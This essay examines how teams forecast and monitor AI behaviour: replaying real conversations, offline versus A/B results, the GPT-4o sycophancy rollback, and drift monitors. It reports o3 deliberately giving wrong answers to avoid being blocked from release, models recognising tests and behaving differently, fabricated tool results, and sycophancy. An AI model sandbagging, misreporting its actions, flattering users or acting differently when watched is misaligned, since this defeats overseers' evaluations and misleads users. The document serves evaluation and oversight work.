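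The difference is smaller than the percentages make it seem. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without those three cases, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, replay scores 20 and the difficult prompts 16. Replay seems better, but the sample is small.

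Replay can also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Some forecasts were much further off, including one for GPT-5.4 that was 21 times too low.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts, compared with 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

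The study's main hypothesis was that replay would beat exactly that simple forecast, that each rate would stay as it was for the previous model. The data did not support it. To score a forecast p against the share k of replies that the grader flagged in production, the researchers used

loss = −[k × log(p) + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals k. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The researchers therefore tried every combination of signs for the 20 differences and counted how many favoured replay at least as much as the real data did. About two-thirds of them did (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that replay is the better forecast overall.

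The average hides large wins and losses:

| GPT-5.4, cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model's rate | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |

Replay forecast the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly, but its error on fabricated facts erased that advantage. The loss function gives most weight to common behaviour, so the result depends largely on a few categories. Without the category that replay underestimated 21-fold, the two methods would have scored almost the same.

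Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. They suggest that replay has a fixed bias, which matters most when little else has changed. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and a team cannot know before release which categories those will be.

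Before release, a team can use replay to forecast which rates will change. Going by the paper's rounded rates, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in about 12 of the 27 comparisons. The production rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those cases, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in 7. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason for the shop to investigate before release. Where replay shows little change, the last measured production rate is at least as good a forecast.

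Replay can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers' audit of replayed conversations would have found this fault, which they call calculator hacking, before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, and they looked for it after the fact. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 production conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit reliably detects anything that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, that result rules out new kinds with a rate above about 3 in 100,000.

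### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replay over written test questions is that a language model may be less likely to recognise it as a test. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the test measures only its behaviour under test. Suppose the shop's chatbot promises a forbidden refund in 0.1% of conversations that it takes for tests and in 1% of all others. If it recognises every test, the shop will measure a rate of 0.1%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the production rate will be about 0.96%, nearly ten times as high. Adding more test questions of the same kind would make the shop's estimate more precise but no closer to the production rate.

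Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replays. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the misclassified production conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

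These figures show what a model can recognise when asked, but its reasoning may not mention this during ordinary work. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before a reply, for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended. They found such statements in 27% of transcripts from tests for scheming and in 0.018% of production conversations. They found none in standard coding and mathematics tests, even though those tests were just as easy to recognise.

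It is becoming harder to write tests that models don't recognise as tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that during part of the training of an earlier model, o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 21%, although that training was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which, in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

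Recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. A model can misjudge what the test rewards. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its release, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The size of the effect is also often unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 for giving little idea of how far, or in which direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a developer needs that information to correct a test result. Without it, it is safer to use material that the model cannot tell from production, which replay comes close to providing, at least for ordinary chat.

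### What replay cannot forecast

Replay finds only behaviour that the sampled conversations bring out. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke rare and severe harms.

A larger sample will not help forecast behaviour in new uses. If the shop's next chatbot can change delivery addresses, no recorded customer has asked the old one to do it. Customers may also change how they write once they learn what the new version does. The study replayed only one reply per conversation, so it could not capture how users would respond. However, the researchers report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

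The way people use the models also changes between releases. For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, which should be closer to those the new model will handle.

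Replay is even harder when the chatbot uses tools. When the shop replays a conversation from March, the order the customer asked about has already arrived, and the policy pages may have changed. Connecting the new chatbot to the real payment tool would be worse, because it could issue real refunds during the test.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by using another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To check its realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The third model mistook the simulated one for the real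 one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a strong result for a difficult setting, but the sessions came only from cases where the researchers had the complete code. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they might share blind spots. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions, which is more useful evidence for forecasting. A shop with two or three tools has a simpler task and could probably write a simulated payment tool by hand.

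Replay requires recorded conversations, which outside auditors rarely have. One public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. A test replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

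Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. For those kinds, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also work less well for other developers' models, since all its conversations were with ChatGPT. An auditor could use WildChat to find large differences between models, but not to show that a system meets a strict limit, because the forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two or three.

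## Deciding when offline results are enough to release a change

An offline score is any result a team gets without exposing users to a change, such as accuracy on test data or a grader's scores on replayed conversations. Offline gains are becoming easier to get. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents at LinkedIn that spent two to three days at a time searching for improvements to existing models. The agents improved the main metric on held-out data for 28 of 100 production pipelines. The study did not cover live experiments, and Ray and colleagues call the possible difference between offline and live results a central limitation.

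The usual live experiment is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the outcomes. A/B tests take days or weeks and use up traffic, so teams would like to know which changes they can release without one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, written at Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) approaches this by asking whether differences in the offline score predicted differences in the live outcome across many past changes, which a team can check in its own records.

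### Why agreement with people does not answer the question

Teams usually validate a grader by checking that it agrees with human labels. Suppose the shop's grader agrees with trained staff about every reply. The shop rewrites the chatbot's prompt, and the share of replies that follow the policy rises by 2 percentage points. The shop still doesn't know whether more customers will get their problems solved, because the new replies might be correct but so long that customers stop reading them.

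The same problem occurs in clinical trials, where a blood marker can correlate with survival among patients and still fail to show which treatments prolong life. Schultzberg proves that correlating with an outcome and showing which changes improve it are independent properties. In one of his constructions, every change affects users only through the measured quality, but higher quality helps users after some changes and hurts them after others, so you can't tell from the offline gain whether the live effect is positive.

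*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) treats agreement between grader and humans as necessary but not sufficient. After its grader passed that check, a video service ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members, comparing written explanations of its recommendations with no explanations. With explanations, viewing of unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2% and sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%, neither of which the grader's scores could have measured.

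### The rule applied to a support agent

Schultzberg's main example is close to the shop's chatbot. The offline score is the share of sampled replies that a grader judges to resolve the request correctly under the policy. The live outcome is the share of requests resolved without a human agent or a second contact within seven days. The numbers are invented:

| | Offline score | Live outcome |
|---|---|---|
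| Average true effect of a change | +0.5 points | +0.05 points |
| Standard deviation of true effects | 2 points | 0.3 points |
| Standard error of one measured effect | 1 point | 0.3 points |

The squared correlation between true offline and true live effects is 0.6, which is fairly strong. But the team only sees measured effects, and noise makes the relationship look weaker. The share of the measured variance that is real is

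offline: 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

live: 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.5

and the squared correlation in the team's records will be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that took this figure at face value might give up on a useful offline score.

Subtracting the known noise from the measured variances corrects the estimate. The squared covariance of the two effects is 0.6 × 4 × 0.09, or 0.216. Dividing this by the product of the measured variances gives a squared correlation of 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and dividing by the product of the true variances gives 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6. This correction works only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, so a team should not compute both measurements from the same conversations. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate was 0.98 instead of 0.6.

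To get from the correlation to a decision, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. For a new change with a measured offline gain of x points, the live effect then has

mean = 0.05 + (0.465 / 5) × (x − 0.5)

variance = 0.09 − 0.216 / 5 = 0.0468

The standard deviation is therefore 0.216 points, and each extra point of offline gain adds only about 0.093 points to the expected live effect. For the risk of a zero or negative live effect to be 5%, the mean has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at 0.356. Solving for x gives

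x = 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 3.8 points

At an offline gain of 2 points, the expected live effect is 0.189 points, or 0.88 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a risk of 19%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Measured offline gain | Risk that the live effect is zero or negative |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 49% |
| 1 point | 33% |
| 2 points | 19% |
| 3 points | 10% |
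| 3.8 points | 5% |

The full rule has two thresholds. The team releases a change that scores above the upper one, drops a change that scores below the lower one, and runs an A/B test on everything in between. With a 5% limit on the risk, the team would release about 7% of changes without an A/B test, drop 2.5% and test the remaining 90%. With a 10% limit, the upper threshold falls to 2.9 points, but the team would still test about 80%. So even a good offline score saves few experiments in this example. A more precise score saves more. Halving the offline noise lowers the upper threshold under the 10% limit from 2.9 to 2.4 points. Adding test cases reduces that noise and usually costs less than using live traffic.

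### A grader that is more accurate on one version

These calculations treat measurement error as random, but a grader can also make systematic errors. Suppose 63% of the old chatbot's replies are good and 65% of the new one's are. If the grader passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, the measured pass rates are 58.55% for the old version and 60.25% for the new one. The measured gain is 1.7 points instead of the true 2, but it is in the right direction, and the rule still works if the grader shrinks every gain by the same factor.

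Now suppose the grader passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The new version's pass rate becomes 0.65 × 87% + 0.35 × 5% = 58.3%, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as a fall of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would not correct this error, but it would make the team more confident in the wrong result.

A team can easily overlook a 3-point difference in the grader's accuracy between versions. One known cause is that language models tend to favour their own writing, which matters whenever a team replaces the chatbot's model with one related to the grader. The remedy is to have people label replies from both versions, then correct each pass rate separately using the method under "Setting up a fair comparison". If the shop knew only that the grader's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, a measured fall of 0.25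 points could reflect any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

### What the record of past changes must look like

The rule also assumes that the next change resembles the past ones. Schultzberg simulated a team that makes two kinds of change, prompt edits and model swaps. The squared correlation between offline and live effects was 0.72 for the edits and 0.02 for the swaps. Pooling them gave 0.27, which is accurate for neither kind of change. When the team applied the pooled rule to model swaps with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the swaps it released had no benefit or did harm. A rule fitted to swaps alone would have required an offline gain of 13.5 points, so the team would have tested all the swaps live.

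The record has to be large, too. In simulations, the share of bad releases exceeded the 5% limit for one record in five when records held 100 past changes, and for 6% of records when they held 400. The record must also include changes that looked poor offline. If a team ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an offline check, the noise correction can subtract too much and make the relationship look perfect when the true figure is 0.6.

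Few teams are likely to have such a record. *AutoLR* (2026), a paper on automating research for recommendation systems, reports nine production launch reviews, but the project's repositories did not keep a fixed link from each offline result to its live result.

Schultzberg tried the rule on data from Upworthy, a US media site that tested rival headlines for the same article on random groups of readers. After exclusions, 183 experiments remained. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise: 93% of the offline variance and 74% of the live variance reflected real differences rather than noise. But the corrected squared correlation between them was only 0.023. At a 10% risk limit, the release threshold was 134 points, and the largest possible gain was 100, so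 the rule required a live experiment for every headline.

Releasing nothing was the right result, since the offline score doesn't predict clicks, but this is a limited test. Schultzberg chose a grader that rewarded clarity, while a headline can get clicks by withholding information, so a weak relationship between the score and clicks is unsurprising. Because the rule released nothing, the data also could not show whether its releases would have been safe, and the evidence for that still comes from simulation.

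### Production studies of offline and live gains

Several companies have published their own comparisons. In the largest, Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) collected 489 pairs of offline and live results from 27 experiments on an AI assistant. Their classifier estimates from a reply whether the user will come back within six hours. They combined its score with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They then applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

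| 113 later comparisons | Classifier alone | Frozen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Firm predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Confirmed by the live experiment | 24 | 58 |
| Live result in the opposite direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result unclear | 17 | 17 |

Almost all of the formula's improvement over the classifier comes from comparisons between capability tiers, where the classifier's score usually predicted the wrong direction. In an earlier batch, it was wrong in all 22 such comparisons. A team that edits a prompt or chooses between training checkpoints is comparing candidates within a tier. There, 25 of the formula's 42 firm predictions were confirmed, compared with 23 of the classifier's 40, which is no clear difference. Li and colleagues use the formula to decide which candidates deserve an A/B test, not which to release, and that seems about right for the evidence. They also point out that engagement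 is not the same as users' welfare.

The most encouraging evidence for relying on offline results comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of the bank's agent for answering questions about card deliveries. The two versions with the largest offline gains cut the failure rate found by graders by 20 to 25 points, and customer satisfaction rose by about 37 points. A version that barely improved offline also barely improved in production.

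Gupta and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that offline improvements will translate into live ones. They had about ten versions, give no correlation coefficient, and had already used the graders to screen out weak candidates. The starting version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could track and reissue cards. An offline score that detects such large differences may be much less useful for choosing between two wordings of a prompt.

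The relationship was much weaker at GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests edits as developers type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests. None of the associations it shows remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. One changed sign between the project's two phases, with models that more often suggested no edit offline associated with more retained text in the first phase and less in the second. But each phase had at most ten usable experiments, so the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

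An offline gain can also come with a loss in production, as it did with the final Copilot model. Its accuracy at filling in several missing lines of code rose from 76% to 82% offline. In a live test that changed only the model, the amount of suggested text that developers accepted and kept for five minutes fell by 12%. The results differed partly because the baselines did. Offline, the team compared the new model only with its predecessor, but in the live test it performed worse than the old system, which combined that predecessor with a separate model that specialised in completing code.

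Live gains can also be smaller than offline gains because other components come between the change and the user. *PAIR* (2026) describes a new way for LinkedIn to find candidates for a list of recommended people. The improvement was large offline but smaller live, because a ranking model and product rules still determined which candidates users saw. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes an experiment at the German online retailer OTTO to find which offline metrics tracked clicks, purchases and units sold. One model served several test groups, each with a different balance of offline metrics. A team without a long record of past changes could use such an experiment to choose its offline metric.

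### How releasing on offline scores hides drift

If the shop has a good record and starts using the rule, it will from then on measure live effects only for changes with middling offline scores. If changes with large offline gains stop helping customers, perhaps because developers have learned to write prompts that get high scores from the grader, the shop will have no live results that show it.

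Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per round and a 10% risk limit. From the seventh round on, offline gains beyond 2 points reduced the live benefit. The simulated team kept releasing about 19 changes per round without an A/B test, and 31% of them now had no benefit or did harm. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected this shift in only 1.7% of runs, which was lower than its 4.7% false alarm rate before the shift.

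The solution is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the would-be releases anyway. Schultzberg calls these tests audit experiments. The sample has to be random, because a team that audits only the changes it doubts will learn little about the ones it trusts. When the simulated team audited 40% of its would-be releases, the monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds.

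Auditing 40% here adds only about eight experiments per round to the 120 or so the team already runs on changes with middling scores. It also doesn't have to delay releases, since most users can receive the new version while a small group keeps the old one for comparison. A team that releases only a few changes a year would do better to test every change, because auditing a sample would take too long to detect anything.

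### What A/B tests and canary releases can miss

Unlike a comparison of this month with last month, an A/B test has both groups use the system at the same time, so a holiday or a news story affects them equally. But a test only detects effects on the outcomes the team measures. *SAGE* (2026) describes an incident at a job-search service in which a measure of poor search results rose by 40% in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, the closest measure of user behaviour, barely moved. At Copilot, the A/B metrics missed duplicated code and insertions in the wrong place. Gong and colleagues wrote 19 test cases for such faults and used them to screen candidates.

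Measuring a candidate's effect in the same experiment used to select it also tends to overstate the effect, because the candidate that looks best has usually benefited from some luck. The Copilot team put 24 candidates through A/B tests and reported the chosen ones' effects from those same tests. The final configuration reduced dismissed suggestions by 10%, but as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, this result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 12 metrics in the experiment. A fresh A/B test of the winner would give a fairer estimate.

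An A/B test can be worse than offline evaluation at choosing between two algorithms, according to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026). Offline evaluation scores both algorithms on the same data, so some of the errors cancel out when the team subtracts one score from the other. An A/B test uses different people for each version, so these errors don't cancel. This argument only concerns chance error, and offline evaluation can still measure the wrong thing.

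In a canary release, a team sends a small share of live traffic to the new version first, to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Nubank starts new versions of its agents at 1% to 5% of traffic and watches satisfaction, errors, and how often the agent hands customers over to staff. If the team assigns the canary users at random and keeps a comparison group, the release is also a small A/B test. If the team starts with one country or with volunteers, differences between the groups may have nothing to do with the new version.

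A canary release is safer because it exposes only a small share of users to the change, but that small share also makes rare mistakes easy to miss. Suppose the shop handles 50,000 conversations a week and sends 2% of them to a new chatbot that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 conversations. The shop would have a 90% chance of seeing no serious mistakes in a week of 1,000 canary conversations, but would have about five a week after full release.

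Faults that affect only some users are also hard to see in an average. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent in spring 2026 to three separate changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Releasing one change at a time and breaking canary results down by feature would make such faults easier to find, although each subgroup would contain fewer users.

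### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had passed both its offline tests and a small A/B test. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

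OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the reward, the score that training teaches the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

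Before release, the update went through OpenAI's usual review:

- **Offline tests:** Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- **Safety tests:** The ones that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.
- **A/B test:** The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers:** Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

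No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to choose between good test results and a few experts' unease. It relied on the test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

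A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it served users well. Schultzberg's rule would have had the same weakness if its live outcome had been user approval, because the rule limits risk only for the outcome the team chooses. OpenAI said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

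OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. Giving testers' doubts more weight will sometimes delay a harmless update, but that is a minor drawback for a system with hundreds of millions of users. The shop could similarly ask experienced support staff to talk to each new chatbot and let them delay its release while someone writes a test for whatever bothers them.

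## Monitoring performance in production

After release, a team repeats the comparison with the test results every day, week or month for as long as the system runs. The hospital can use real outcomes for this, while the shop has to rely mainly on its grader.

### Control charts

The simplest monitor is a control chart, which factories have long used to watch production lines. The team plots each period's result and investigates any that fall outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the expected value. For these limits, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives a false alarm rate of about one in 370 observations if the results follow a normal distribution.

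Suppose 50 of the hospital's patients deteriorate each month and the model's sensitivity is 80%. The standard deviation of the monthly figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the lower limit is 63%. If sensitivity falls to 70%, each month has only a 14% chance of landing below the limit, and the chart will take about seven months on average to raise an alarm. (This ignores deteriorations that nurses prevent, which also lower the measured figure.)

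The chart is slow because it judges each month alone. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls. In the form given in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, adapted here to watch only for falls, the sum after month i is

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + z_i − k)

where z_i is the month's shortfall in standard deviations and k is half the size of the shift that the team wants to detect. The sum returns to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long run of good months doesn't hide a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, six mediocre months would look like this:

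| Month | Sensitivity | Shortfall (z) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 72% | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.71 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 70% | 1.77 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 72% | 1.41 | 3.86 |
| 6 | 70% | 1.77 | 5.13 |

No single month comes near 63%, but the sum crosses the limit in month 6. SAS's *XCHART Statement* quotes a 1976 estimate that a cumulative-sum chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects that shift about four times as fast as an ordinary control chart. Ordinary charts are still fine for sudden, large failures.

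The choice of h trades false alarms against delay. A standard approximation gives these averages for k = 0.5 and normally distributed results:

| Limit (h) | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a fall of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |

False alarms can be more frequent with real data. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a cumulative-sum chart gave a false alarm about every 161 observations, instead of the intended 370, when the data were strongly skewed. Percentages based on a few dozen patients are often skewed, so the hospital should simulate its own chart before relying on the table.

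### Why repeated testing misleads

Many teams run an ordinary significance test on the latest data each day. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, so thirty independent daily tests have a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will eventually raise an alarm on a stable model if a team keeps repeating it.

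In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common test for monitoring a language model that grades another system's outputs. The test compares the grader's recent scores with human labels and runs again after every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

If a team knows how many times it will check the system, it can divide its overall error level by that number. With an overall level of 5% and 30 checks, each test would use a level of about 0.17%, and the chance of any false alarm would stay below 5%. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses this correction for monitors with a fixed schedule of reviews. The correction doesn't help a team that wants to keep checking indefinitely, because the level for each test would shrink towards zero.

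### A test that allows continuous checking

Some sequential tests stay valid however often the team looks and whenever it decides to stop. One family works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is still performing well. Here is a version for the hospital, which wants an alarm if sensitivity falls below 80%:

1. Set a running score to 1.
2. Each time a patient deteriorates, multiply the score by 1.5 if the model missed the patient and by 0.875 if it raised an alarm.
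3. Raise an alarm about the model if the score ever reaches 20.

If the model still misses 20% of these patients, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the model misses fewer, the average is below 1. In both cases, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal guarantee behind such monitors. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient, for years, with a total false alarm risk of at most 5%.

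The two multipliers are the values of 1 + λ(m − 0.2), where m is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct alarm, and λ, the size of the bet, is 0.625 here. The guarantee holds for any λ from 0 to 5, as long as the team chooses it before seeing the patient's outcome.

The choice of λ affects the delay. A value of 0.625 is best for detecting a fall in sensitivity to 70%, and detection would take about 110 deteriorating patients, or a little over two months. If the team will accept only a 1% risk of a false alarm, the score has to reach 100, and detection takes more than three months. If sensitivity falls only to 75%, detection with the same bets would take around 2,500 patients, or four years. Halving λ would cut that to about eight months. In practice, the software usually adjusts the bet as it goes, using only past outcomes.

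A long period of good performance also delays detection, because it shrinks the score. After a year at 80% sensitivity, the hospital's score would typically be below one in a million, and a fall to 70% would then take almost a year longer to detect. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring models of loan risk, uses tests that restart to address this. A cumulative-sum chart does much the same when it returns to zero. But a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers can guarantee only a long average time between false alarms. For a system that will run for years, that seems better than a lifetime guarantee on false alarms with a delay that keeps growing.

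Another sequential method monitors the gap between test and production directly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced it to ignore harmless changes in the data and raise an alarm only when performance suffers. It also works when labels arrive late and in batches. The monitor calculates an upper bound on the loss in the test, U₀, and a lower bound on the average loss since release, L_t, which holds at all times together. It raises an alarm when

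L_t > U₀ + tolerance

so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates.

This method needs a large test set to work well. A standard formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured test loss to get U₀, where n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted chance that U₀ is too low. With 2,000 cases and a δ of 2.5%, that adds 3 percentage points, on top of whatever tolerance the team allows. The method also averages over the whole period since release, so a late decline shows up slowly. If the system's error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, the average takes three months to rise by 2 points, even with perfect measurement.

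### Drift statistics

In many applications, labels arrive too late for any of these tests to give a quick warning. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower will default. Teams therefore often compare the inputs instead, since these are available immediately. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts cases into bins and calculates

PSI = the sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

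where p is a bin's share of production cases and q is its share of the reference data. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose half of the customers' questions in the shop's test concerned deliveries and half concerned refunds. Before Christmas, deliveries rise to 75% of questions. Then

PSI = (0.75 − 0.5) × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + (0.25 − 0.5) × ln(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27

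which is enough for an alarm. But if the chatbot answers 95% of both kinds of question correctly, its overall accuracy is still 95%, and the shift is harmless.

In January the mix returns to half and half, so the PSI is zero. That month, the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. If a fifth of refund questions concern purchases between 15 and 30 days old, and the chatbot gets all of these wrong, its accuracy on refunds falls to 76% and its overall accuracy to 85.5%. The PSI cannot detect this concept drift, even with more bins or input variables, because customers are asking the same questions as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the labels in its test for concept drift.

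The PSI also depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, its expected value is about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the two sample sizes. With ten bins and 200 cases in each sample, that is 0.09, so chance alone will often push the index above 0.1. Significance tests, by contrast, can flag differences too small to matter when samples are large. The problem of repeated testing also arises across inputs when a team monitors dozens of them.

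Drift statistics are still useful for finding broken inputs. If the hospital gives missing values their own bin, the PSI will quickly show when laboratory results stop arriving. A team can also apply the PSI to the model's outputs, for example to check whether the number of alarms has suddenly doubled, but neither use estimates the model's accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

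A model's probabilities give an estimate of its accuracy. If it assigns a 90% probability to each of 100 answers, and its probabilities are well calibrated, about 90 of the answers will be right.

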